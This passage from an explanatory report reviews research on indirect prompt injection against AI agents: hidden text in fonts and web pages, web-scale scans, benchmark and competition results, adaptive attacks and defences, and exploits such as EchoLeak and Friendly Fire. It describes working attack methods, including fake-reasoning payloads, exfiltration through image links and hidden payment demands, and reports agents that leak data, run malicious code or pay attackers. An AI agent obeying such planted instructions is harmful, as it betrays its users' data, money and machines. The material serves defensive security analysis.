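An instruction hidden in a picture can only reach an agent that processes pictures, and one hidden in sound would need an agent that processes audio. The picture may contain text too faint for a person to notice, or slight changes to many pixels that alter how the model interprets it but leave it looking the same. There is some evidence for the faint-text version. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2025 proof-of-concept report by the browser company Brave on invisible instructions in screenshots, which describes vulnerabilities in the AI browser Comet and its competitors. The studies of summaries and manuscripts all used text, so they can't support the pixel and sound versions.

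Formatting can hide an instruction from a person who sees only the rendered version of a text while the agent reads the stored version. For example, rendered Markdown normally shows a link's label but not its address, so an agent that receives the raw Markdown reads more than the person does. Fonts can create a larger difference, because a font file determines which shape the computer draws for each stored character. Someone who alters the file can make a stored sentence appear on the screen as a different one.

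Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used altered fonts to hide company slogans and political messages in documents, and checked whether models passed them on to the user. With PDFs, models passed on slogans 70% of the time and political messages 63% of the time. With web pages, the rates were 47% and 20%. These percentages are consistent with about 30 trials each, in which case a measured 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 85%. The difference between slogans and political messages in PDFs may therefore be due to chance.

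One copy of the hidden text succeeded 10% of the time, and repeating it raised the rate to as much as 50%. Text near the top of a document also succeeded more often than text near the bottom. Xiong and colleagues tested six models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, which passed on the hidden content in 77% to 80% of trials. They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. But they compare GPT-4.1 with two Claude 3 models, which are older and made by a different company, so either age or developer could explain the difference.

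The same study used the fonts to test whether an agent would email out private data, but this is one set of sandbox tests on models that their developers have since replaced. The font would not fool an agent that reads a screenshot, since the agent gets the same shapes as the person. The results also don't carry over to Markdown, where an attack depends on whether the software passes the raw text to the model.

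### How many web pages carry planted instructions?

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) to find out how often real pages contain a payload. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as demands to disregard earlier instructions. The pages came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the team added results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines.

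This produced 31,206 matches. Many were tutorials, code examples or news articles about prompt injection, which contain the same phrases but aren't addressed to an agent. The team reviewed the matches, partly in groups of near-identical cases, and confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

Only the Common Crawl results can be used to calculate a base rate, because the team searched Censys and Shodan only for pages that already contained one of the phrases. Common Crawl supplied 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. It covered 1.2 billion pages, so about 8 pages per million contained a phrase. The rate for hosts was 11 per million. Including the 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan would wrongly raise these rates to about 10 pages and 82 hosts per million.

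An agent that read 10,000 randomly chosen pages a year would meet a page with a planted instruction about once every twelve years. A million such agents would together meet about 80,000 a year. But agents don't choose pages at random. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and highest among those ranked between 100,000 and one million, though job listings and shopping pages had higher rates even on some popular sites. A few site owners also greatly affect the page count. One template, which asks for a story about some topic, accounts for 1,463 pages on two hosts.

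Of the Internet Archive copies of these pages available from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This figure can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the sample excludes pages whose instructions were removed before October 2025.

### Where the instructions were and what they asked for

Slightly over half of the 15,387 instances were in response headers, which an agent never receives if it works from extracted text, an outline or a screenshot. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, 1,996 in structured data (machine-readable descriptions, mostly for search engines), 675 in comments and 221 in page metadata. About 87% were invisible to a person. When the team reloaded the pages with instructions in ordinary elements in January 2026, they found only 236 visible instances, and 1,583 had disappeared.

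Site operators had planted most of the instructions on their own pages, including 80.6% of the instances in Common Crawl. Contributors to platforms, such as people posting job advertisements, planted 17.6%, and users writing comments planted 1.8%. The stranger who writes to the bookkeeper is most like the commenters, who planted 220 instances on 127 pages.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by aim. One instruction can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

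| Aim | Instances | Pages | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the system | 8,894 | 7,311 | Produce random numbers or endless text |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 3,358 | Do not copy or train on this content |
| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear override | 2,632 | 1,460 | Drop the current task, for no evident purpose |
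| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | Recommend a product or cite this page |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |

Most of these hidden instructions are part of a dispute between websites and scrapers. The paper classes disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to a scraper may only want to keep it away. Instructions to steal data, the danger in the bookkeeper's case, were extremely rare. They appeared on ten pages, which would be one page in 120 million even if all ten came from Common Crawl. Another 141 pages contained commands of the kind that delete files or databases, which could do serious damage if an agent with the right access ran them.

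### Do models obey what is already on the web?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the planted instructions, each with its page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. Eleven were open models of various sizes, from families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, and two were closed. The models followed the planted instruction instead of summarising in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%).

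Models obeyed hidden instructions much more often when given extracted text (3.9% of runs) than when given source code (1.1%), a structured outline of the page (1.1%), or the full server response (0.2%). The authors argue that source code contains clues that a passage is hidden, while in extracted text the passage looks like any other sentence. This is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The longer formats often exceeded what a model could take in, and about a quarter of runs with the full response ended in an error. Extracted text also leaves out headers, so models given that format could not obey instructions placed in a header.

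Small models followed the injected instructions most often, in 8% of runs with extracted text. Across all formats, the closed models followed them in 0.6% of runs and pointed out the injection in 25%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

These rates are far below the 16% and 29% that Verma and Yadav measured, although both studies used summaries. Verma and Yadav wrote their own payloads for their own pages, whereas the real payloads were mostly crude. Letting a model see the source code is also weak protection, since instructions in page-description tags and comments worked in the earlier study even though the models could see the code.

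Multiplying the base rate of hidden instructions by the rate at which models followed them gives about one altered summary for every eight million pages read. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 100 test cases were all different, while the web contains many copies. It also covers only summaries, not how often an agent with tools would go on to do something harmful.

### Google's scan and what both scans miss

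*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) reports that Google's security team also searched Common Crawl. The team searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each passage belonged naturally to its page, and reviewed the remaining cases by hand. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates the post to April 23, 2026.

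Many of the instructions were pranks, such as an invisible request to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to promote their business. Some tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and several would have deleted the user's files. Google judged these malicious examples unsophisticated and found no significant use of the better methods researchers had published in 2025. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

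The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the figure is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, but a rise from 1,000 to 1,320 would be hard to explain that way unless the cases weren't independent, for example because one person copied a prank across a large site. Google also doesn't give the size of each snapshot, which affects how many cases a search will find.

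The two scans agree that most planted instructions are crude, but they are not independent. They used neighbouring editions of the same archive and similar lists of phrases, and many pages keep their instructions for months, so both scans could have counted the same pages. Searching for the best-known phrases also tends to find the least skilled attackers. It misses a polite, specific request in Portuguese, or one split up so that no known phrase appears. Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound for this reason, and they mention a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that describes obfuscated injections and others that appear only when a page runs.

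Both scans also miss instructions in images and on most social media. Cloaked pages are especially hard to detect because a site can reserve its payload for agents and give the archive's crawler a harmless version. Common Crawl doesn't include private inboxes or shared files, so the base rate for the web can't be used to estimate how often the bookkeeper's mail contains hidden instructions. A criminal who wants one firm's client list has little reason to put the payload on a public page and hope the firm's agent visits, when an email would deliver it directly.

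## How often can planted instructions make an agent act for an attacker?

In most of the tests of hidden text, the model only wrote a summary or a review. To find out whether a planted instruction can make an agent send a file or spend money, researchers have to give the agent tools and check what it does with them.

### How a test is built

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test scenarios built at Google DeepMind, each with a user task, some tools, a planted instruction and a way to check what the agent did. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the agent has tools for arranging tutoring and recording health data. The agent works normally until the booking tool returns its result, where the attacker has inserted a payload meant to make the agent record a particular blood pressure and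 heart rate.

A program scores the agent's next step, giving 0.4 points for calling the health tool the attacker wanted and up to 0.6 for filling in the values the attacker chose. The attack counts as a success only if the total is above 0.99. An agent that records the blood pressure the attacker chose but a different heart rate scores 0.82, which counts as a failure here but would be a success in a study that counted partial hijacking.

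Many tests also check whether the agent finished the user's task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate yes-or-no question, because an agent can avoid hijacking by giving up. If the bookkeeper's assistant stopped work whenever it saw a suspicious email, the attack success rate would be zero, but she would have no draft replies. An agent does well under this scheme only if it ignores the payload and still uses the rest of the message.

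### Why early results ranged so widely

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and puts fixed payloads in the results that tools return. Alizadeh and colleagues built data-theft tests on it, and their attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average. Shapira and colleagues reported much higher success rates, above 80% across five agents, and Chen and colleagues reached up to 93% with payloads in mobile notifications. In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues' benchmark for web agents, agents started on the attacker's task in up to 86% of scenarios but completed it much less often.

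Some of this spread comes from how people report the results. The 20% is an average, while the 86% and the 93% are the highest figures in their studies. WASP's 86% also counts partial hijacking, a detail that citations tend to omit. For instance, *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", which a reader could easily mistake for the rate at which attackers achieved their goals.

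An agent that starts the attacker's task but doesn't finish it is not necessarily safe. It may have stopped because it detected that something was wrong, or because it lacked the skill to complete a task with several steps. In the second case, a more capable agent would be more dangerous, even if it were no easier to fool.

The attacker's goal also matters. In the 2026 competition described earlier, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's real work. For example, an attack might try to make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. Kurakin and colleagues instead paired each user task with an action from an unrelated field. A related action is probably easier to disguise as part of the job, although neither study compared the two kinds.

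These early rates are now mostly out of date. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed payloads like AgentDojo's had stopped working on newly released frontier models by mid-2025. Current evidence has to come from attackers who write new payloads, and public competitions are one way to recruit them.

### What competitions found, model by model

The competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, and had almost 2,000 participants. Direct injections succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect injections in 27.1%. The difference was greatest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for direct and 36.8% for indirect.

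These rates are higher than the 3.4% of attempts given earlier, apparently because a session can include several attempts. The large gap between direct and indirect attacks suggests that the models had learned to resist malicious instructions from users better than those that arrived through tools, although participants chose their own methods and the more skilled ones may have preferred indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, with low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

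The 2026 competition used only indirect attacks. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 (about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 19,600 attempts). The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) and Kimi K2 (4.8%) were in between. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

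Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to hijack. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and attack success was weak (−0.31), and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of hard science questions but were hijacked at very different rates. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

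How often attacks on a model succeed also depends on the kind of agent it runs. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer through its screen and 8.9% when it called tools. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, inserting fake reasoning that the agent might mistake for its own, worked only 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Despite the low average, some templates worked across many scenarios and models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks telling the agent that it was in a simulation with special controls. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

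Most models in this competition had their reasoning mode turned off, to keep the comparison fair to models that lack one. Many agents now reason before they act, so a trick that imitates reasoning may work better or worse on them. In the rerun of successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it, but one model is too few to settle the question.

### What developers report for newer models

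Developers publish results for newer models in system cards, which describe a model's testing before release. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison from the Claude Opus 5 card. The comparison gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan, which hosted both competitions.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
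|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

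The table is good evidence that Opus 5 resists this set of attacks better than its rivals do, but weaker evidence that it would do better against new attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the competition attacks that had targeted its own models, for use in robustness research. Later models may therefore have been trained on similar attacks, and a developer that made better use of the data would score better on this type of benchmark. Anthropic also published the comparison in a document about its own product.

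Results for a single model can vary more across settings than results for different models do. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%.

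For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives an attack success rate of 7.03% per attempt in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. VentureBeat's headline figure for a browser is 31% before safeguards. Opus 4.8 did worse in coding than the older Opus 4.6, so either the attack had improved or the model had become less resistant. The attack on Opus 4.8 came from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which adapts to the model it targets.

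Browsers are difficult to protect partly because a browser agent can do so many things. Anthropic mentions visiting addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files, all of which an attacker could exploit. A hijacked agent can do less in a coding environment with few tools.

Attackers also differ in strength. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which "very strong" attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The single-attempt rate is about nine times the 0.5% rate for the same model in the competition, where anyone could enter and most attempts were presumably weaker.

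Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every test of prompt injection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is "more resistant". The system card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its agent tests, and that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A model can therefore get better at resisting instructions planted by third parties while becoming more willing to help a malicious user.

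### Have defences closed the gap?

Attacks succeed least often against models protected by extra software. In a browser test of Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone. With a feature called auto mode, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. Auto mode scans what the model reads for injections and uses a separate classifier to review risky actions before they happen. The Decoder ran an article headlined *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

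If the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.8%. The attacker's method also matters more than the sample, since an adaptive attack may succeed far more often, as it did in CAISI's tests.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several kinds of attack that all follow the same loop. A person or program proposes payloads, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the most promising payloads to write the next batch. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks raised them above 90% for most of the defences.

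Two of the defences are spotlighting, which uses special marks to tell the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful payload presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to complete before it could carry out the user's request. Repeating the request does not help against this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of carrying out that request.

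These results show that the defences can be broken, but not that an ordinary criminal would break them 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence worked at all, not how hard it was to defeat. They also tested each defence separately, while a developer can combine several. Most importantly, newer models have had another year of training against such attacks.

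### A stronger attacker against newer models

Kurakin and colleagues tested some of these newer models in November 2026. They attacked with 16 agents in eight teams that shared notes and could see one another's best payloads. Each agent could test 20 payloads, which allowed up to 320 attempts per scenario. In the strongest version of the attack, all 16 agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable model in the study.

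| Model under attack | Scenarios lost within 150 attempts (of 100) | Scenarios lost within 320 attempts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 |

Kurakin and colleagues write that less than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models. But the new attack eventually succeeded against the most resistant of these models in a third of the scenarios.

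The attacker's capability made a large difference. Attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash won no scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, while those running on Gemini 4 Argon won 13. In the transcripts, the stronger attacker was quicker to concentrate on promising payloads and better at making its request look like information that the user's task required. A low attack success rate may therefore become outdated as soon as attackers get a better model, even if the defended model doesn't change.

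Attackers can also improve by learning from earlier successes. The strongest attacker succeeded in 66 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash when it used a fixed list of strategies, and in 95 when it started with an empty list and added each new strategy that worked. Most published tests restart the attacker from scratch in each scenario, so they don't measure this effect.

The 34% is a poor estimate of how often theft would succeed, because the attacker's goals were all random and mostly harmless, like recording a heart rate. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model ignores planted instructions in general, not whether it recognises a crime. They add that routine steps can be harmful in combination, as when listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals amounts to ransomware. But a model that follows a planted instruction to record a heart rate might still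 refuse one to send a stranger the client list. The change from near immunity to 34% could therefore come partly from the milder goals and not only from the better attacker.

Google had also turned off the protective software that normally surrounds its models. Kurakin and colleagues ran one smaller test with that software on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios, an older model (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and a weaker attacker. The attack succeeded in six scenarios within 25 attempts, while an existing public attack succeeded in two. In the main test, attacks had succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in at least 97 of 100 scenarios. Too many conditions changed at once to say how much of the drop in successful attacks came from the software.

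The attacker also received a score after every attempt, including partial credit for near misses. The stranger emailing the bookkeeper gets no such feedback, but could buy the same assistant, practise on a similar inbox, and send the bookkeeper only the email that worked. Dziemian and colleagues found that when an attack had worked once on a Claude or GPT model, it worked again on that model at least half the time. However, their reruns used exactly the same scenario, and the bookkeeper's inbox would differ from the stranger's copy in ways that could make the attack fail.

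### Training on more attacks, or on more kinds of attack

Developers often harden a model by collecting attacks that work on it and training the model to resist them. But He and colleagues found that more successful attacks don't always make better training material. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working payloads, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

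The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. They then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen. The most successful method hijacked the PISmith copy in 47.5% of the test cases and the RL-Hammer copy in 27.5%. The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or training method.

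With only 40 test cases, the first gap is 19 cases against 11, and the other gaps are one or two cases. The results give little reason to think that the larger collection is harmful, but they do show that a developer can't assume it will help.

He and colleagues think the problem is repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can collect rewards by rewording that trick for every new task. Both programs include measures meant to encourage variety, but these depend on wording, so changing some capital letters or adding irrelevant text can satisfy them. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise argues that a test that leaves out a whole technique can make a model look safer than it is, however well the attacker adapts.

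PIPETTE, a system built by He and colleagues, rewards an automated attacker for finding new strategies. A language model first describes how each successful payload redirected the agent. The software breaks these descriptions into a small set of recurring strategies, and another model gives each new payload a score, *E*, from 0 to 1 for how fully the known strategies explain it. A successful payload earns an extra reward of 1 − *E*, and a failed one earns nothing. A reworded version of an old trick might have an *E* of 0.95 and earn 0.05, while a new trick with an *E* of 0.2 would earn 0.8.

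In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets a reward of zero whether it gives up or obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two failures. PIPETTE also gives the defending model feedback on individual tokens and trains it to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that standard AgentDojo attacks, which don't adapt, succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after the training, up from 61.86% before.

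Attackers who could revise a payload about 250 times did better, succeeding in 0% to 10% of 40 test cases, depending on which of three models they faced. The researchers had picked these cases because simple attacks had already worked on them when Qwen3-4B had no protection, so the 10% rate applies to cases known to be vulnerable, not to tasks in general. Four successes in 40 cases are also compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

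The bigger uncertainty is the attacker, which ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters. He and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more resources might succeed more often. The Google DeepMind results suggest that the difference could be large, since Gemini 4 Argon had no losses until it faced a stronger attacker, and then it had 13. PIPETTE shows that more varied training can protect small open models from weak adaptive attackers, but nobody has yet reported how well it would work against a strong one.

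### Limiting what the agent can do

Some defences try to detect a payload and remove it before the agent reads it, but they can also remove information the agent needs. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security, PromptGuard blocked slightly more payloads than another defence, PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, compared with 58.10% with PIPETTE.

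Detection and training both rely on a model's judgement of text, so an attack's success rate against these defences is meaningful only if the study also reports how strong the attacker was and how many attempts it had.

Other defences limit what a hijacked agent can do. Kurakin and colleagues mention CaMeL and FIDES, two designs that apply established principles of computer security to agents. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's abilities and preventing untrusted text from determining which steps it takes.

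Before opening any mail, the bookkeeper's assistant could, for example, use her request to fix a list of permitted steps: read this morning's messages, write replies and save them as drafts. Ordinary software would then block every other action. The stranger's paragraph could still cause the model to request the client list, but the software would block the request regardless of the email's wording or the number of attempts.

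A low attack success rate in a test is very weak evidence that a defence like this is secure. If the software works, it blocks every forbidden action by design, so testing more payloads will not change the rate, but an attacker who finds a way around it may be able to use the same method every time. Evaluators need to examine the rules and the code that enforces them, as they would with any other access control.

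They also need to ask which harms the rules cover. The assistant is allowed to write drafts, so the stranger could still get it to put the wrong bank account number in a draft reply to a customer. A strict rule can also prevent useful work. If the bookkeeper asks her assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, it can't list the steps before reading the email. She would have to approve the steps herself or let the email influence what the assistant does.

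Some designs fall between the two approaches. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode reviews actions instead of text, which gives an attacker less control over its input, but it is still a model and can make mistakes. Conseca, another design that Kurakin and colleagues cite, uses a language model to write the rules for each task, so evaluating it requires checking both whether the rules are right for the task and whether the agent can break them.

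## Have agents been hijacked in real use?

Reports sometimes present a proof of concept or a real-world attempt as confirmed harm. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, describes agents making unauthorised payments, "resulting in financial losses". The entry is based on research by the security company Zscaler, which found real websites designed to make agents pay. But Zscaler reported payments only by its own agents, in a test with no real money.

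### Researchers' exploits of real products

The stranger's email to the bookkeeper closely resembles EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit mentioned earlier. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retells it from the account published by its discoverers, Aim Labs. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the email and files that the employee can open. The attack began with an email from outside the company. It was worded as an ordinary business request to a human reader, so it got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email told Copilot to write the most sensitive information in its context into a web address and include that address in the answer.

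Copilot couldn't send mail, so the data had to leave in the web address. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. An ordinary link would still have needed a click, so the researchers used the address of an image, which the employee's software tried to load automatically. Microsoft also blocked images from unapproved sites. The researchers got around this with a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetched the address and delivered the data to their server. The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image, and the payload included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email.

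EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything in the email or in Copilot's answer, though they did have to use Copilot. Two of the three safeguards that failed, the link remover and the image rule, were ordinary software with gaps that Microsoft could close even if Copilot kept treating data as instructions.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published its advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on June 11. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, but they write that the private report and the fix prevented harm.

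A bank's assistant had a similar weakness. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report that sending a customer €0.02 with a payload in the payment description could make the assistant show the customer a phishing message. Their company, Blue41, sells protection for agents and did the test for the bank.

Coding agents can run commands, so an attacker who hijacks one may be able to take over the user's computer. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes one such attack, Friendly Fire, on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, the researchers took geopy, a popular library for looking up geographic coordinates, and added documentation that made a malicious program look like part of a routine security check. When a user asked the agent to assess the library's security,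 the agent ran the program. The user in this scenario is following normally good advice to check unfamiliar code before using it.

The attack needs the agent to be in a mode where it approves its own commands. Claude Code calls this auto mode. A feature of the same name stopped every browser attack on Claude Opus 5, but Friendly Fire worked on three other Claude models doing a different job. According to The Hacker News (2026), most earlier attacks on coding agents used configuration files, which make Claude Code ask whether the user trusts the folder. Friendly Fire uses a README, the text file that introduces a project, which doesn't trigger that question. Anthropic had released three patches against the configuration-file attacks in six months, but none of them covers attacks through a README.

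The same payload worked on all four models the researchers tried, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security company Salt Security, told ITPro that this points to "a structural property of how these agents work" rather than a software bug. The result suggests that the weakness isn't limited to one developer's models, but it doesn't show how often the payload would work on each model.

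Mozilla's 0DIN team showed in June 2026 that an attacker can get a coding agent to run malicious code without putting that code in the project. In the demonstration, described in eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, Claude Code followed a project's routine setup steps, which led it to fetch the code from elsewhere and run it. This gave the attacker remote control of the developer's machine. Scanning the project's files beforehand would have found nothing obviously malicious.

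Some exploits of agents don't involve planted instructions. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security used a browser extension to hijack Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, and some of these read the user's email, documents and calendar. It didn't check whether the click was real, so the other extension could fake one. An ordinary check would fix this. The model received a legitimate task and nobody tricked it with text, although the article presents this and three other July attacks as examples of one flaw. The attack also requires the victim to have a malicious extension installed, which is much harder to arrange than sending an email.

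### Web pages that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found on live websites. In one, a site posed as the documentation for a Python library and used search keywords to rank highly when developers or their agents looked for help. Text hidden off the edge of the page, and in the structured data meant for search engines, claimed that fixing a certain error required a $3 licence key. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet, and the page would then produce a fake key. Ten projects on GitHub led to similar pages.

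Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler ran these tests in a sandbox and told the agent to work independently, but it calls the results "measurable real-world impact".

The report establishes that someone is trying to make agents pay, but not whether any agent has. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the page asks for, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker had used the wallet in earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had made it, because the page shows human visitors the same offer. Card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet at all.

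The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed models to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. Zscaler reports that two of the 26 models misjudged the site, each under a different condition. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other web pages without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Every model recognised the fake when the real site was there for comparison.

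### Malicious skills and tool servers

Attacks can reach agents through skills that users install, as well as through web pages that agents visit. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Software flagged 4,287 of them as suspicious. The team ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys to see whether it sent them anywhere or did anything else its description didn't mention. This narrowed the list to 762, which two researchers examined by hand. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected.

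One of the 157 malicious skills was a calculator that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. Another sent the attacker a hidden copy of every email the user wrote. A single attacker, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, made 54.1% of the skills, so the count is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them. The team treats this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, though a registry might also remove a reported skill as a precaution.

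The true number is probably higher. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Across all the candidates, that rate would add about 80 attacks. Another 93.2% of the rechecked candidates contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the 60-second test. If just a tenth of those triggers were malicious, that would add nearly 400.

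The rate also varies with the registry and the criteria used. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from another registry, ClawHub, and confirmed malicious instructions in 76. That rate, 1.9%, is about twelve times the one Liu and colleagues found. Both are rates among available skills and don't measure how many people were harmed.

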